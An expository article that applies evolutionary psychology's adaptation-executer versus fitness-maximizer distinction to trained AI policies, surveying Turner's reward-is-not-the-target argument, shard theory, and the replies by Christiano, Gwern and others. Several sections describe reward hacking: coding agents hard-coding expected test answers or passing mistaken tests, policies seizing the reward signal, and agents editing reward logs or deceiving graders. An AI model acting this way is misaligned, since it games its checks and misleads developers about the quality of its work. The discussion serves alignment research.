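# Trained AI policies as adaptation executers rather than objective maximizers

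## The distinction in biology and what it means for a trained policy

An adaptation executer responds in ways that natural selection, or a similar process, kept because they worked in past conditions, whether or not they work now. An objective maximizer chooses actions by their expected effect on one quantity, and changes its behavior when a different action would increase that quantity more. The distinction comes from evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a product of natural selection. Evolutionary psychologists use it to argue that people and other animals are not trying to spread their genes.

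AI safety researchers have borrowed the distinction to ask what kind of system machine learning produces. Developers train an AI system by scoring its behavior and adjusting it to raise the score. The result might be a system that pursues the score, or a collection of habits that happened to raise the score during training. The two can be very hard to tell apart as long as conditions stay the same as in training.

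### Adaptation and adaptiveness

The usual wording comes from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Fitness here means, roughly, the average number of offspring that a given design of animal leaves, with some credit for the offspring of its relatives. An adaptation is a feature that selection produced because it solved a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly.

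Mutation produces variants, and the genes of those that leave more descendants spread over generations. This process doesn't select an action for a particular animal in a particular situation. Mechanisms already in the animal's brain and body take in information and produce its behavior. According to Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, if this behavior helps the animal reproduce, and not by chance, then the mechanisms helped its ancestors reproduce, and present conditions still resemble ancestral ones in the respects the mechanisms depend on. The mechanisms keep operating even when that resemblance is gone.

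Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as an example. Children who grow up in close contact from infancy tend to feel little sexual interest in each other later. Among foragers, the other infants around were often relatives, so this lowered the risk of inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children were raised together in small groups from infancy, and the same mechanism led them to avoid suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides think this avoidance gained the children nothing in particular, and that whether it did is irrelevant to explaining it, whereas someone who expects behavior to maximize fitness would have to find out what they gained.

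In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) distinguishes adaptive traits from adaptations. A trait is adaptive if it promotes reproduction now, and it is an adaptation if past selection designed it for some function. Symons points out that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it currently benefits anyone. Conversely, winning a lottery may help someone raise more children, but no one has an adaptation for winning lotteries.

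Symons discusses smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, to whom tobacco and cannabis were new. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, and it clearly damaged their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods had more trouble finding wives. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden benefit, which a researcher who assumes that behavior serves fitness would have to look for. He considers the case useful because a substance that the brain did not evolve to handle can reveal how the brain works.

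Evolved behavior can still work well. *From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) predicts that organisms should cope well with situations that were common in their past and very important, reasonably well with those that were common but less important or rare but very important, and poorly with those that were rare and unimportant. The "ancestral environment" in this theory is a statistical composite rather than a specific place. It combines the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected reproduction.

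Most people in AI safety know the distinction through the example of taste buds, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. Calories are now plentiful enough in rich countries to do harm, but taste buds have not changed. People find ice cream delicious because it has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral diet. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody who was deliberately maximizing the spread of their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

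He also insists on distinguishing the taste bud's cause, physical structure and effects, which the word "purpose" blurs together. Its cause is a long history of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. Physically, it is a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that makes a person want more of the same. In a modern city, it may lead to overeating and fewer children. Only the sensor and its wiring are present in the person, and the tongue has no mechanism for stopping when sugar no longer helps.

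### Organisms as if they maximized

By contrast, empirical biologists in many fields have assumed since the 1970s that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing something like their lifetime number of offspring (Grafen 2008, *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*). Research projects built on that assumption often succeed.

Robin Dunbar, whom Symons quotes as an opponent, held a strong form of the view, in which the variety of social arrangements within a species comes from a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, that takes different shapes in different circumstances. Austin Hughes objected on grounds of method, arguing that widespread behavior affects fitness now and that a biological explanation should cite those effects, because appealing to past advantages is weak. Both points have some merit. Animals do vary their behavior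 with circumstances, very often in ways that help them reproduce, and a single rule that covers many cases is attractive. Researchers can also count offspring, but they can't observe the Pleistocene.

Tooby and Cosmides agree that this flexible, well-fitted behavior is too common to be luck, and they explain it by conditional rules. In the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus*, an individual typically begins life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. All the fish share this rule, even though their behavior differs. Symons compares Dunbar's deep rule to a chess program whose only line of code is "win", which contains the goal but no method for achieving it.

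Grafen's own project is to find out whether the as-if habit has a mathematical warrant. He concedes that most technical opinion since 1958 holds that it has none, and that natural selection optimizes no version of fitness in any useful sense. His approach is to write down two separate objects and then prove links between them. One is the Price equation, which tracks genes. Let pᵢ be the frequency of a gene within individual i, let wᵢ be that individual's number of successful gametes (eggs or sperm that end up in offspring), and let w̄ be the population average of wᵢ. Then the average gene frequency changes from one generation to the next by

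Δp = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ/w̄) + E[(wᵢ/w̄) Δpᵢ]

The covariance is the part due to selection, since a gene spreads when its carriers leave more gametes than average. The remaining term covers uneven transmission, and biologists can often neglect it. In that term, Δpᵢ is the difference in gene frequency between an individual and its gametes. Grafen's other object is an optimization problem in which we choose, from a set Φ of possible phenotypes (bodies together with their behavior), the φ that maximizes f(φ). This problem contains no genes or generations.

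To connect the two, Grafen lets f be the number of successful gametes. He imagines switching one individual to another phenotype in Φ and asks whether a gene marking that individual would become more common. If all members of the population do equally well and no such switch would make the marker spread, then no member could have left more gametes with a different phenotype, so they all already solve the optimization problem. In a related paper, *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen argues that a precise link of this sort entitles biologists to treat the individual as a maximizing agent.

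This defends the practice, but only as a way of saying that animals behave as if they were maximizing f. An animal can be at the maximum of f because it has an excellent set of reflexes. The set Φ already limits the information available to an animal, including which events its behavior can depend on, and f counts gametes under the conditions that the model describes. The proof doesn't require the animal to compute f, or to find the new maximum if conditions change. Tooby and Cosmides allow as-if maximizing as a thinking aid, provided that nobody forgets it is a metaphor, and the dispute is mostly about people who did forget.

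### The Deep Blue objection

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the distinction between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness was confused. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, executes instructions, and it also picks moves that maximize the expected value of its position. These descriptions are compatible because the first covers how the machine works and the second covers what it achieves. The commenter argued that organisms likewise maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations. On this view, organisms that do badly in a strange environment had wrong built-in expectations, which can happen to a chess computer too.

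The objection is sound as a point about words. If "maximizer" means only something that tends to bring about a lot of some quantity, then many executers are maximizers, and Grafen's result makes that precise. But Deep Blue is an odd example to use for this objection, because its instructions generate possible continuations, score them and select the move with the best score. Its move depends on the score even in a position that nobody has ever played. In this narrower sense, "maximizer" refers to a particular kind of mechanism, which an organism may or may not contain.

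The two descriptions then predict different behavior. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds really tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which does not happen. The as-if view cannot explain every such case by mistaken expectations, either. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They understand the consequences of this choice and still do not have more children.

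Symons argues that if "expected fitness" is defined broadly enough to also cover contraception, the hypothesis becomes a tautology. It then amounts only to the statement that behavior is as adaptive as the mechanisms that produce it make it.

However, the two descriptions lead to different predictions only after the environment changes. In the old environment, a creature that liked sugar and a creature that calculated the reproductive value of fruit would have eaten much the same meals, so an observer could not have told them apart by watching them eat.

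### Drives and routines

Adaptation executers can be flexible, although the word "executer" suggests something rigid. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* allows that some evolved mechanisms work by seeking goals. These are likely to be near goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and never fitness itself. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander writes that evolution installed hunger in him, and he worked out for himself how to open a refrigerator and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. To get food, a hungry person plans, compares shops, learns a new city's bus routes and gets round a locked door. Hunger is an adaptation, but people satisfy it as flexibly as one would expect of a maximizer.

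So the label "adaptation executer" has to be relative to some quantity. A person can execute adaptations with respect to fitness and still pursue food or company intelligently. Likewise, an AI system that does not pursue its training score may still pursue something else.

People also make the opposite mistake and read purpose into a fixed routine. The stock example is the digger wasp. A female leaves a paralyzed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes inside as if to check it, then comes out and drags the cricket in as food for her young. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again without it. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous in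 cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, for mindless behavior that looks intelligent.

The story is only partly true. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did report the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species stopped repeating the routine after two or three rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a related species, which broke the routine after four displacements of the prey on two days and after seven on another. In the largest trial that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of each of 31 wasps up to 15 times. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, ten broke the routine, and the others gave up the search or did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the repetition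 was useful, because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in from a bad position.

Keijzer calls the popular version misleadingly one-sided, and the data support this. The wasp is still a fair example of a routine that looks more thoughtful than it is until someone interferes with it. But the rigidity of a routine has to be measured, and forty trials on one wasp turned out to be a poor basis for predicting how others of its species behave.

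AI researchers built the artificial counterpart in the 1980s. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program that played a video game without explicit models of its world. The game, Pengo, takes place in a maze of ice blocks where bees chase a penguin and kill it if they get close enough, and both sides can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Pengi's play looked planned, but according to *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), its operation involved no plans. Most of the field assumed at the time that organized action comes from making a plan and carrying it out.

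Matthew Ginsberg had argued that a system of this type needs a stored response for every possible situation, and that the number of situations is too large for this to work. Chapman replied with another program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. It places one visual marker on the block to copy next, another on a loose block with the same letter, and a third on top of any junk lying on that loose block. It clears the junk, moves the block, shifts the first marker up one place and starts again. Chapman's demonstration used 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead acted correctly in all of them, with a decision circuit of 152 logic gates and no model of the world.

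The vision part of Blockhead was partly a cheat, since it read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, and Chapman calls the problem trivial. Still, the example shows that a few heuristics that pick up on the right features can handle an astronomical number of situations nobody has listed in advance, as long as those situations share the features. When they don't, the heuristics may fail. Chapman lists among the best criticisms of Pengi that it is "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations", though he attributed this to that particular program and hoped that learning from practice would help.

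### From organisms to trained policies

In machine learning, a policy is the trained system seen as a rule that turns what it observes into actions. For a game-playing program, the observation is the state of the screen and the action is a button press. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Reward is a number that the training process assigns to behavior: points in a game, say, or whether a piece of code passed its tests. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The biological terms carry over roughly like this:

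| In biology | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Organism | Policy |
| Fitness | Training objective: the quantity that training pushes up, such as reward |
| Natural selection | The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent |
| Ancestral environment | Training distribution: the range of situations met in training, and how often each came up |
| Adaptation | Heuristic: a learned response to features of the situation, with no calculation of its effect on the training objective |
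| Evolutionarily novel environment | Off-distribution conditions: those that differ from the ones met in training |

The analogy with biology is inexact in places, because gradient descent and natural selection differ in ways that matter for some of the arguments. An adaptation can also be a drive like hunger, and a policy with something similar would pursue it by planning rather than through a single triggered response. Tooby and Cosmides suspected that no computational system could hold "maximize your fitness" as a goal, but this claim may not apply to trained policies at all. Fitness is totaled over whole lives and across relatives, so no animal can observe it. Reward can be as simple as a mark showing that a set of tests passed, and a capable policy might well represent that and aim for it.

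The difficulty of telling an adaptation executer from a fitness maximizer when both eat the same meals does carry over to trained policies. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to pass tests, and it now passes nearly all of them. The agent may have learned many good programming habits, or it may work out each time what the tests will accept and write that. Both kinds of agent earn the same reward on the training tasks, so the company can't tell from the reward which one it has. A task whose tests contain a mistake could separate them, because an agent relying on good habits might write correct code that fails, while one working out what the tests accept might write incorrect code that passes.

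Researchers disagree about whether training produces heuristics, pursuit of the training objective, or some mixture. They also disagree about what happens off-distribution, and whether a policy that runs on heuristics is safer there or just fails in ways that are harder to predict.

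## The case that training builds heuristics and not a pursuit of reward

The best-known argument for heuristics is AI alignment researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally do not learn to maximize reward. Textbooks in the field describe agents as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal, and Turner believed this himself throughout his doctorate in reinforcement learning theory.

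Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward signal that pizza normally sets off, with no pizza, over eating a pizza that set off no signal. This definition concerns only what the agent chooses. Turner allows that an agent could meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it, so a bundle of heuristics could in principle qualify.

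Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning (the kind that trains neural networks) will not produce agents that value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also thinks people mistakenly treat reward as a utility function, a scale of how good different outcomes are. On that view, the point a robot gets for putting trash away represents how much a tidy room is worth. On his account, the point strengthens the robot's routines for spotting, fetching and disposing of trash, and has no further meaning to the robot.

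The same question comes up in the study of people and animals. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward in natural agents. Reward should be a simple signal that drives learning, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner keeps the idea that reward is a learning signal but drops the idea that it is also the agent's aim.

### What reward strengthens

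Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thought that the shop is nearby, the expectation of a nice evening, and the habit of taking out your wallet at a cash register, none of which is about reward. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have become stronger, and after enough such meals you might care a good deal about reward itself. Turner accepts that this can happen, but argues that the most direct route to it starts with someone who already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

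Turner then replaces the pizza eater with a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. When the person presses the button, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and the positions of its own arms, so the reward strengthens its responses to those things. Later the robot learns how the button works and could press it. Turner questions why it would, because although pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

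One reply is that the robot might have thought about reward from the start, such as "if I put this away, I'll be rewarded". Turner answers that if the training room has blue walls, the robot might equally have thought "if I put this away, the wall will be blue" and learned to pursue blue walls. We don't usually worry about that, and he sees no better reason to assume the robot started with the thought about reward. This is a fair challenge for a simple robot, but it is weaker for a system that already has some reason to represent its reward and none to connect walls with trash.

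The mathematics behind all this is short. After the policy takes action a in situation s, a policy-gradient method changes the network's weights by

Δθ = α · A(s, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ stands for all the weights in the network, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that a policy with those weights takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The learning rate α is a small number that controls the size of the step. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, uses the episode's total reward in place of the advantage.

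Reward enters the formula only through A, which scales the change that the training program makes after the action. The policy doesn't need to receive reward as an input or predict it. So Turner is right that the formula contains no instruction to pursue reward.

The formula doesn't quite support Turner's original wording, which was that reward reinforces the computations that came before it and produced the rewarded action. He corrected this in November 2022, because policy gradients don't do so in general. They make certain actions more likely in certain situations by changing the weights that most affect those probabilities, and some of these weights may have played little part in the original decision. If a network has an active internal signal for "this will earn reward", an update can connect that signal to the action even if the signal had no influence on it before. Turner mentions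 this possibility and calls it only one of several directions in which an agent's values might develop.

### Actions that training never tries

Reinforcement learning has theorems that seem to contradict Turner. They show that certain algorithms, given enough time, arrive at a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Value iteration is the example he uses. It keeps a table with an estimate V(s) of the future reward available from each state s, and repeatedly updates every entry:

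V(s) ← maxₐ [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

In this rule, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that action leads to, and γ is a discount slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. A large reward raises the value of the states next to it, then of their neighbors, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1,000 fifty steps away still adds about 600 to the value of the present state. Turner remarks that if the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, the finished policy would travel there and take it.

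People's brains don't force them to do this, and he thinks the reason is limited exploration. The theorems assume that the algorithm takes every state and action into account, but a real agent learns from what it has done. It would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once, so it never tries most of them, including most ways of seizing its own reward signal.

In an example with invented numbers, a policy has two ordinary actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and takes each about half the time. A third action seizes the reward signal and gives a reward of 100, but its probability is one in a billion. The average reward is about 0.5, so the actions' advantages are +0.5, −0.5 and +99.5.

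Suppose first that we could calculate the average update exactly. In the usual setup, each action has a score that determines its probability, and the average update to that score is the action's probability times its advantage. This gives +0.25 for the better ordinary action, −0.25 for the worse one and about +0.0000001 for seizing the signal. Because the last number is positive, seizing the signal would replace the other two actions if training followed the exact calculation for long enough.

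Real training has to estimate this average from the actions it samples. Over a million episodes, the expected number of times that the policy tries the third action is a million divided by a billion, or 0.001. In about 999 of every thousand training runs, the policy would never try that action, so training would never reinforce it. The action's probability would also shrink as the policy settled on the better ordinary action. Training would therefore almost certainly produce a policy that takes the action with a reward of 1, even though the best possible policy would seize the signal.

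The protection is fragile, however. If the policy took the third action even once, a single unrestricted update with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise its probability from one in a billion to about one in 330, and the policy would soon try it again. Turner considers a similar case, in which an AI bumps into its reward button early in training. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what pressing it would do. So this part of the argument depends on developers arranging the training environment well.

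The argument from limited exploration also depends on the shortcut being rare. One in a billion episodes may be a reasonable estimate of how often a policy would try breaking into the computer that records the reward. But a coding agent can often pass its tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and it may stumble on that quite frequently. If it did so once in a thousand episodes, it would try the shortcut about a thousand times in a million episodes, and training would strengthen it. Limited exploration therefore makes a policy unlikely to learn to seize a well-protected reward signal, but does much less to stop it from learning to cheat. The cheating might still be a heuristic, such as "when the tests are visible, copy their answers", with no general pursuit of reward behind it.

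### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory as an account of what training builds, if not a pursuit of reward. A shard is a set of learned computations that influences decisions in contexts similar to those in which reward strengthened it. On this view, a person's values are a large collection of such influences, which experience builds up from a few crude, innate reward signals.

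A small child first gets hold of a juice pouch more or less by luck, and the sugar triggers reward. This strengthens whatever led up to it, perhaps a tendency to grab a pouch that is within reach. Later, when the child knows roughly where things are in the house, reward strengthens responses that use this knowledge, such as going to the kitchen. After a few years the child has something we can fairly call a desire for juice, which can support quite elaborate plans. This desire still depends on context, and is much stronger when the child sees the pouch.

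According to LessWrong's entry on *Shard Theory*, when a shard leads to reward, the circuits that implement it become stronger, so it is more likely to activate again in similar circumstances. In Turner's example, most of what makes you care about a friend probably formed while you were with people, so seeing the friend resembles those occasions more than reading about the friend does. This would explain why people tend to care more about those in front of them. A single fixed utility function would need a special clause to produce the same effect.

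Several shards are usually active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for and against plans. A child's liking for lollipops supports a trip to the sweet shop, while the memory of the dentist counts against it. The plan with the most overall support wins, which might be to buy the lollipop and brush carefully afterward. Neuroscientists describe a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain handle fleeing, mating and tracking prey, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one control the muscles. Unlike the shards in the theory, which are learned, the lamprey's regions are largely inherited.

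Pope and Turner think that genes supply only simple reward circuitry and a way of learning, and that people learn most of what they value during their lives. They therefore compare an AI policy to the brain of one person growing up, and regard evolution as a poor guide to how AI systems will turn out. Critics reply that political attitudes and many biases are partly heritable. Turner answers that mathematical ability is also heritable, even though genes don't contain algebra, and that genes may affect how easily a part of the brain learns it.

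Shards can be more capable than the word "heuristic" suggests. The LessWrong entry says a large network could contain shards intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, and suggests that this might explain why people act against their better judgment. A shard that formed around putting trash away could plan a route, open doors and put off a small job to finish a larger one. A policy with such a shard would pursue tidy rooms about as flexibly as a hungry person pursues food, but it would still be an adaptation executer with respect to reward.

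Some versions of shard theory claim much more than this. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a LessWrong discussion, examines how several claims that readers associate with the theory hold up now that language models write out their reasoning before they answer. One is that the shards which plan will come to dominate the rest, another is that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and a third is that developers can reliably shape those values by choosing when to give reward. The last two are hard to reconcile. If early accidents have large and lasting effects, reliable shaping requires detailed knowledge of what each reward does inside the network. The theory doesn't supply that knowledge, and it offers little help in predicting how strong a shard will be or which one will win.

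If this argument is right, it changes what developers should worry about. Turner concludes that they should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize, because they won't get a system that maximizes it. They should instead ask what kinds of thinking a given series of rewards will build.

### Planning systems

Turner's essay appeared to be about reinforcement learning in general. In September 2023 he added a note limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods. He named REINFORCE and PPO, a later refinement of REINFORCE that developers have used widely to train language models. A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from rewards, without using a model of the environment to predict what an action would lead to.

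AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, does use one. Before each move it simulates many continuations. A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes the rule that its predecessor AlphaGo followed at each step of a simulation, and AlphaZero's has the same form:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + u(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the average value, roughly the chance of winning, of the positions that the search has examined after move a. The term u(s, a) is a bonus that makes the program look at moves it has examined little. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a neural network trained on the results of earlier games estimates the value of unfinished positions. So this program does compare actions by their expected effect on an estimate of its reward. Where the search reaches the end of the game, reversing the scores for winning and losing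 would change the program's choices without retraining.

Turner agrees that a search which scores outcomes by the reward itself is optimizing reward, but he says that most of AlphaZero's skill comes from its learned evaluations, which may track something that went along with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. The writer Gwern Branwen replies that a longer search corrects such errors. Go programs of this type will give up territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, because their search counts only wins and losses. Gwern's argument is stronger where the search reaches, but Turner may be right about positions in which the program relies on a quick evaluation. Winning and receiving the reward are the same event in Go, so watching the program play can't show which one it is pursuing.

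Another difficulty is that the training method doesn't determine what the trained network does internally. Gwern points out that a model-free method can produce a network that has learned to plan. Turner's note describes how the updates work, so finding out whether a particular policy looks ahead requires examining that policy.

### How much the argument establishes

Turner's most effective point is that evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue fitness. This counterexample shows that we can't infer that training must produce something that pursues reward just because it selects for high reward, even if evolution is a bad model of machine learning in other respects. But it doesn't show how often the conclusion is false. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, considered humans weak evidence about trained policies because so much goes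 on in a brain besides a search for behavior that earns reward.

Turner gives a more specific version of this argument. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so it doesn't favor agents that optimize for reward. This is right, but selection doesn't favor agents that care about the task either. As long as reward and task coincide, which kind of agent training produces must depend on something else, such as what the network already represents or which behavior it learned first.

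Turner thinks an agent will usually come to care about its task before it cares about reward, and will then protect that goal. A robot that already aims to put trash away could foresee that pressing the reward button would change its aims and leave the trash on the floor, so it would avoid the button. He believes people refuse addictive drugs for much the same reason. This is plausible for an agent that already has such a goal and such foresight, but it can't explain why the agent came to care about trash before it cared about reward, which is the point in dispute.

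The human evidence is also less one-sided than the pizza story suggests. Turner thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal. He expects trained agents to have only a secondary interest in reward, though he grants that some people care about it strongly.

In the comments on Turner's essay, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggested a weaker claim, that a trained agent might or might not end up pursuing reward. After its first few successes, an agent might come to want the completed task, the reward or some of each, and he thinks it is generally hard to predict which. The argument supports roughly this weaker claim, since it removes the assumption that a trained policy must pursue reward but leaves open how many do. Christiano expects training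 to strengthen reward-directed reasoning in policies that understand their situation well.

Part of the disagreement was about terminology. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought it already contained Turner's basic point, since it distinguished the objective used in training from whatever objective the trained system ends up with. He and Turner agreed that reward works by reinforcing what is in the network, but disagreed about whether to keep calling reward an objective.

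Turner has since given up one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early to become a system's main goal, and that a system wouldn't have learned about reward that early in training. People, for example, value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward circuitry. But language models are pretrained on text that includes material about reinforcement learning before they receive any reward. Turner now accepts that reward-directed thinking may already be present when reward training begins, and that this training could then strengthen it. The 2022 essay had mentioned pretrained language models only as a case he had not yet analyzed.

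In a follow-up about the language models of 2025, he says he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that these models know about reward early on. Another is that they may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may come to behave that way themselves. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritize reward if they wanted to, perhaps just by telling it to. He still stands by his main claims and thinks the measurements on language models so far support them.

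The follow-up separates two behaviors called "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, such as writing in the answers to the tests. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner says that almost all the cases researchers have observed are specification gaming, and he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to do so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

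The new criteria are narrower than his 2022 definition. A coding agent that reliably wrote incorrect code to satisfy mistaken tests would meet the original definition, but it would meet the new criteria only if writing that code amounted to deceiving the grader.

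## The case that broad training produces a policy that pursues reward

Reward can strengthen thoughts about reward as well as thoughts about the task. If the thought "choose what I expect to earn reward" helps lead a model to a high-scoring answer, training will make the model rely on it more. Christiano raised this objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He expected that in a system that understands the world well, picking whatever leads to reward would outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should eventually favor pursuing reward.

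The difference in performance comes from flaws in the reward. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 coding tasks, the tests for 30 contain a mistake. An agent that aims at correct code may fail those 30 however skilled it is, while an equally skilled agent that aims at passing tests can pass all 30. Christiano thought developers would have to work extraordinarily hard to make reward and task completion coincide. Another commenter said that models trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like. Limited exploration gives little protection, because agents encounter small flaws during ordinary work.

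Turner replied with the example of an agent in a maze that gets reward for turning right when the exit is on the right, and none for turning right into a wall. Getting more reward requires distinguishing exits from walls, so gradient descent builds features that represent the layout of the maze. There is no similar pressure for the network to represent where the training program stores the reward in a computer.

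This argument works for the maze because knowing about the stored reward wouldn't help the agent choose a turn. But when a coding agent is trained with imperfect tests, knowing what the tests check does help it choose what to write. Turner's own reasoning therefore suggests that training will build features that represent what the tests check. Those features wouldn't guarantee that the agent cares about passing tests in general, but they could form the basis of such a goal.

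### Planning inside a network

Turner limits the argument to model-free methods, but Gwern objects that these methods can still train a network that plans. In Gwern's example, an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a high reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose the left lever. If the rewards then swap, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly reverses the habit. A recurrent network carries memory from one step to the next. If it is trained with the same method and can see its past rewards, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches, even though its weights are frozen.

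Five failures might be enough to justify switching levers. In an invented example, the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and the odds that the levers have just swapped start at 1 to 1,000. A failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. After five in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, and switching is now more likely to bring a reward. Gwern thinks the trained network does a calculation like this and is therefore maximizing reward, even though the training method contains no model of levers.

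It could also have stored the rule "switch after five failures". Gwern accepts that planning takes a lot of computation and that a rule requiring less can replace it once the situation is familiar. Testing the agent with different payoff rates might distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that recalculated the odds would switch after a different number of failures.

There is some evidence of planning in richer settings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes recurrent agents that learned by model-free methods to survive in a simulated world, where they had to explore and remember patches of food. The agents developed structured exploration and an implicit form of planning. But an agent can plan how to reach food without having any concept of reward. Gwern's objection shows that the training method doesn't prevent a policy from pursuing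 reward, but we need some other reason to expect that it will.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) gives one possible reason why broad training would produce a policy that pursues reward. It describes an AI as containing cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions, such as a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when trash is near. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it, so we should expect a trained AI to contain patterns whose behavior got them selected.

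To make "influence" more exact, they suggest removing a pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how much the AI's choices change:

influence = KL(π without the pattern ‖ π)

Here π is the AI's probabilities for its possible actions in some context, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The divergence is zero if removing the pattern doesn't change the AI's action probabilities. They offer this only as an illustration, since zeroing some weights may not remove anything meaningful.

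Some patterns count as motivations. An "X-seeker" is a pattern that supports whatever actions it expects to lead to X. This definition is so loose that X could be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use it to predict what an AI will do, without claiming that the AI contains a separate part that holds the goal.

The main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine its reward. Reward determines how much influence a pattern will have when the company deploys the AI, and that influence has long-run effects on the world. We find out how strongly training selects for a motivation by placing it in this chain of causes and asking whether pursuing it would increase the pattern's influence in deployment.

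An agent motivated to write correct code earns fairly high reward, but it misses the reward available from passing mistaken tests and pleasing the reward model. Another agent might be motivated to increase the reward recorded in the log files. If it can't edit the logs, its best option is to pass more tests, and training will strengthen the motivation. If it can edit them, it may do that instead, but this doesn't increase the reward used in training, so it doesn't strengthen the motivation. Whether training selects for a motivation can therefore depend on what the AI can do.

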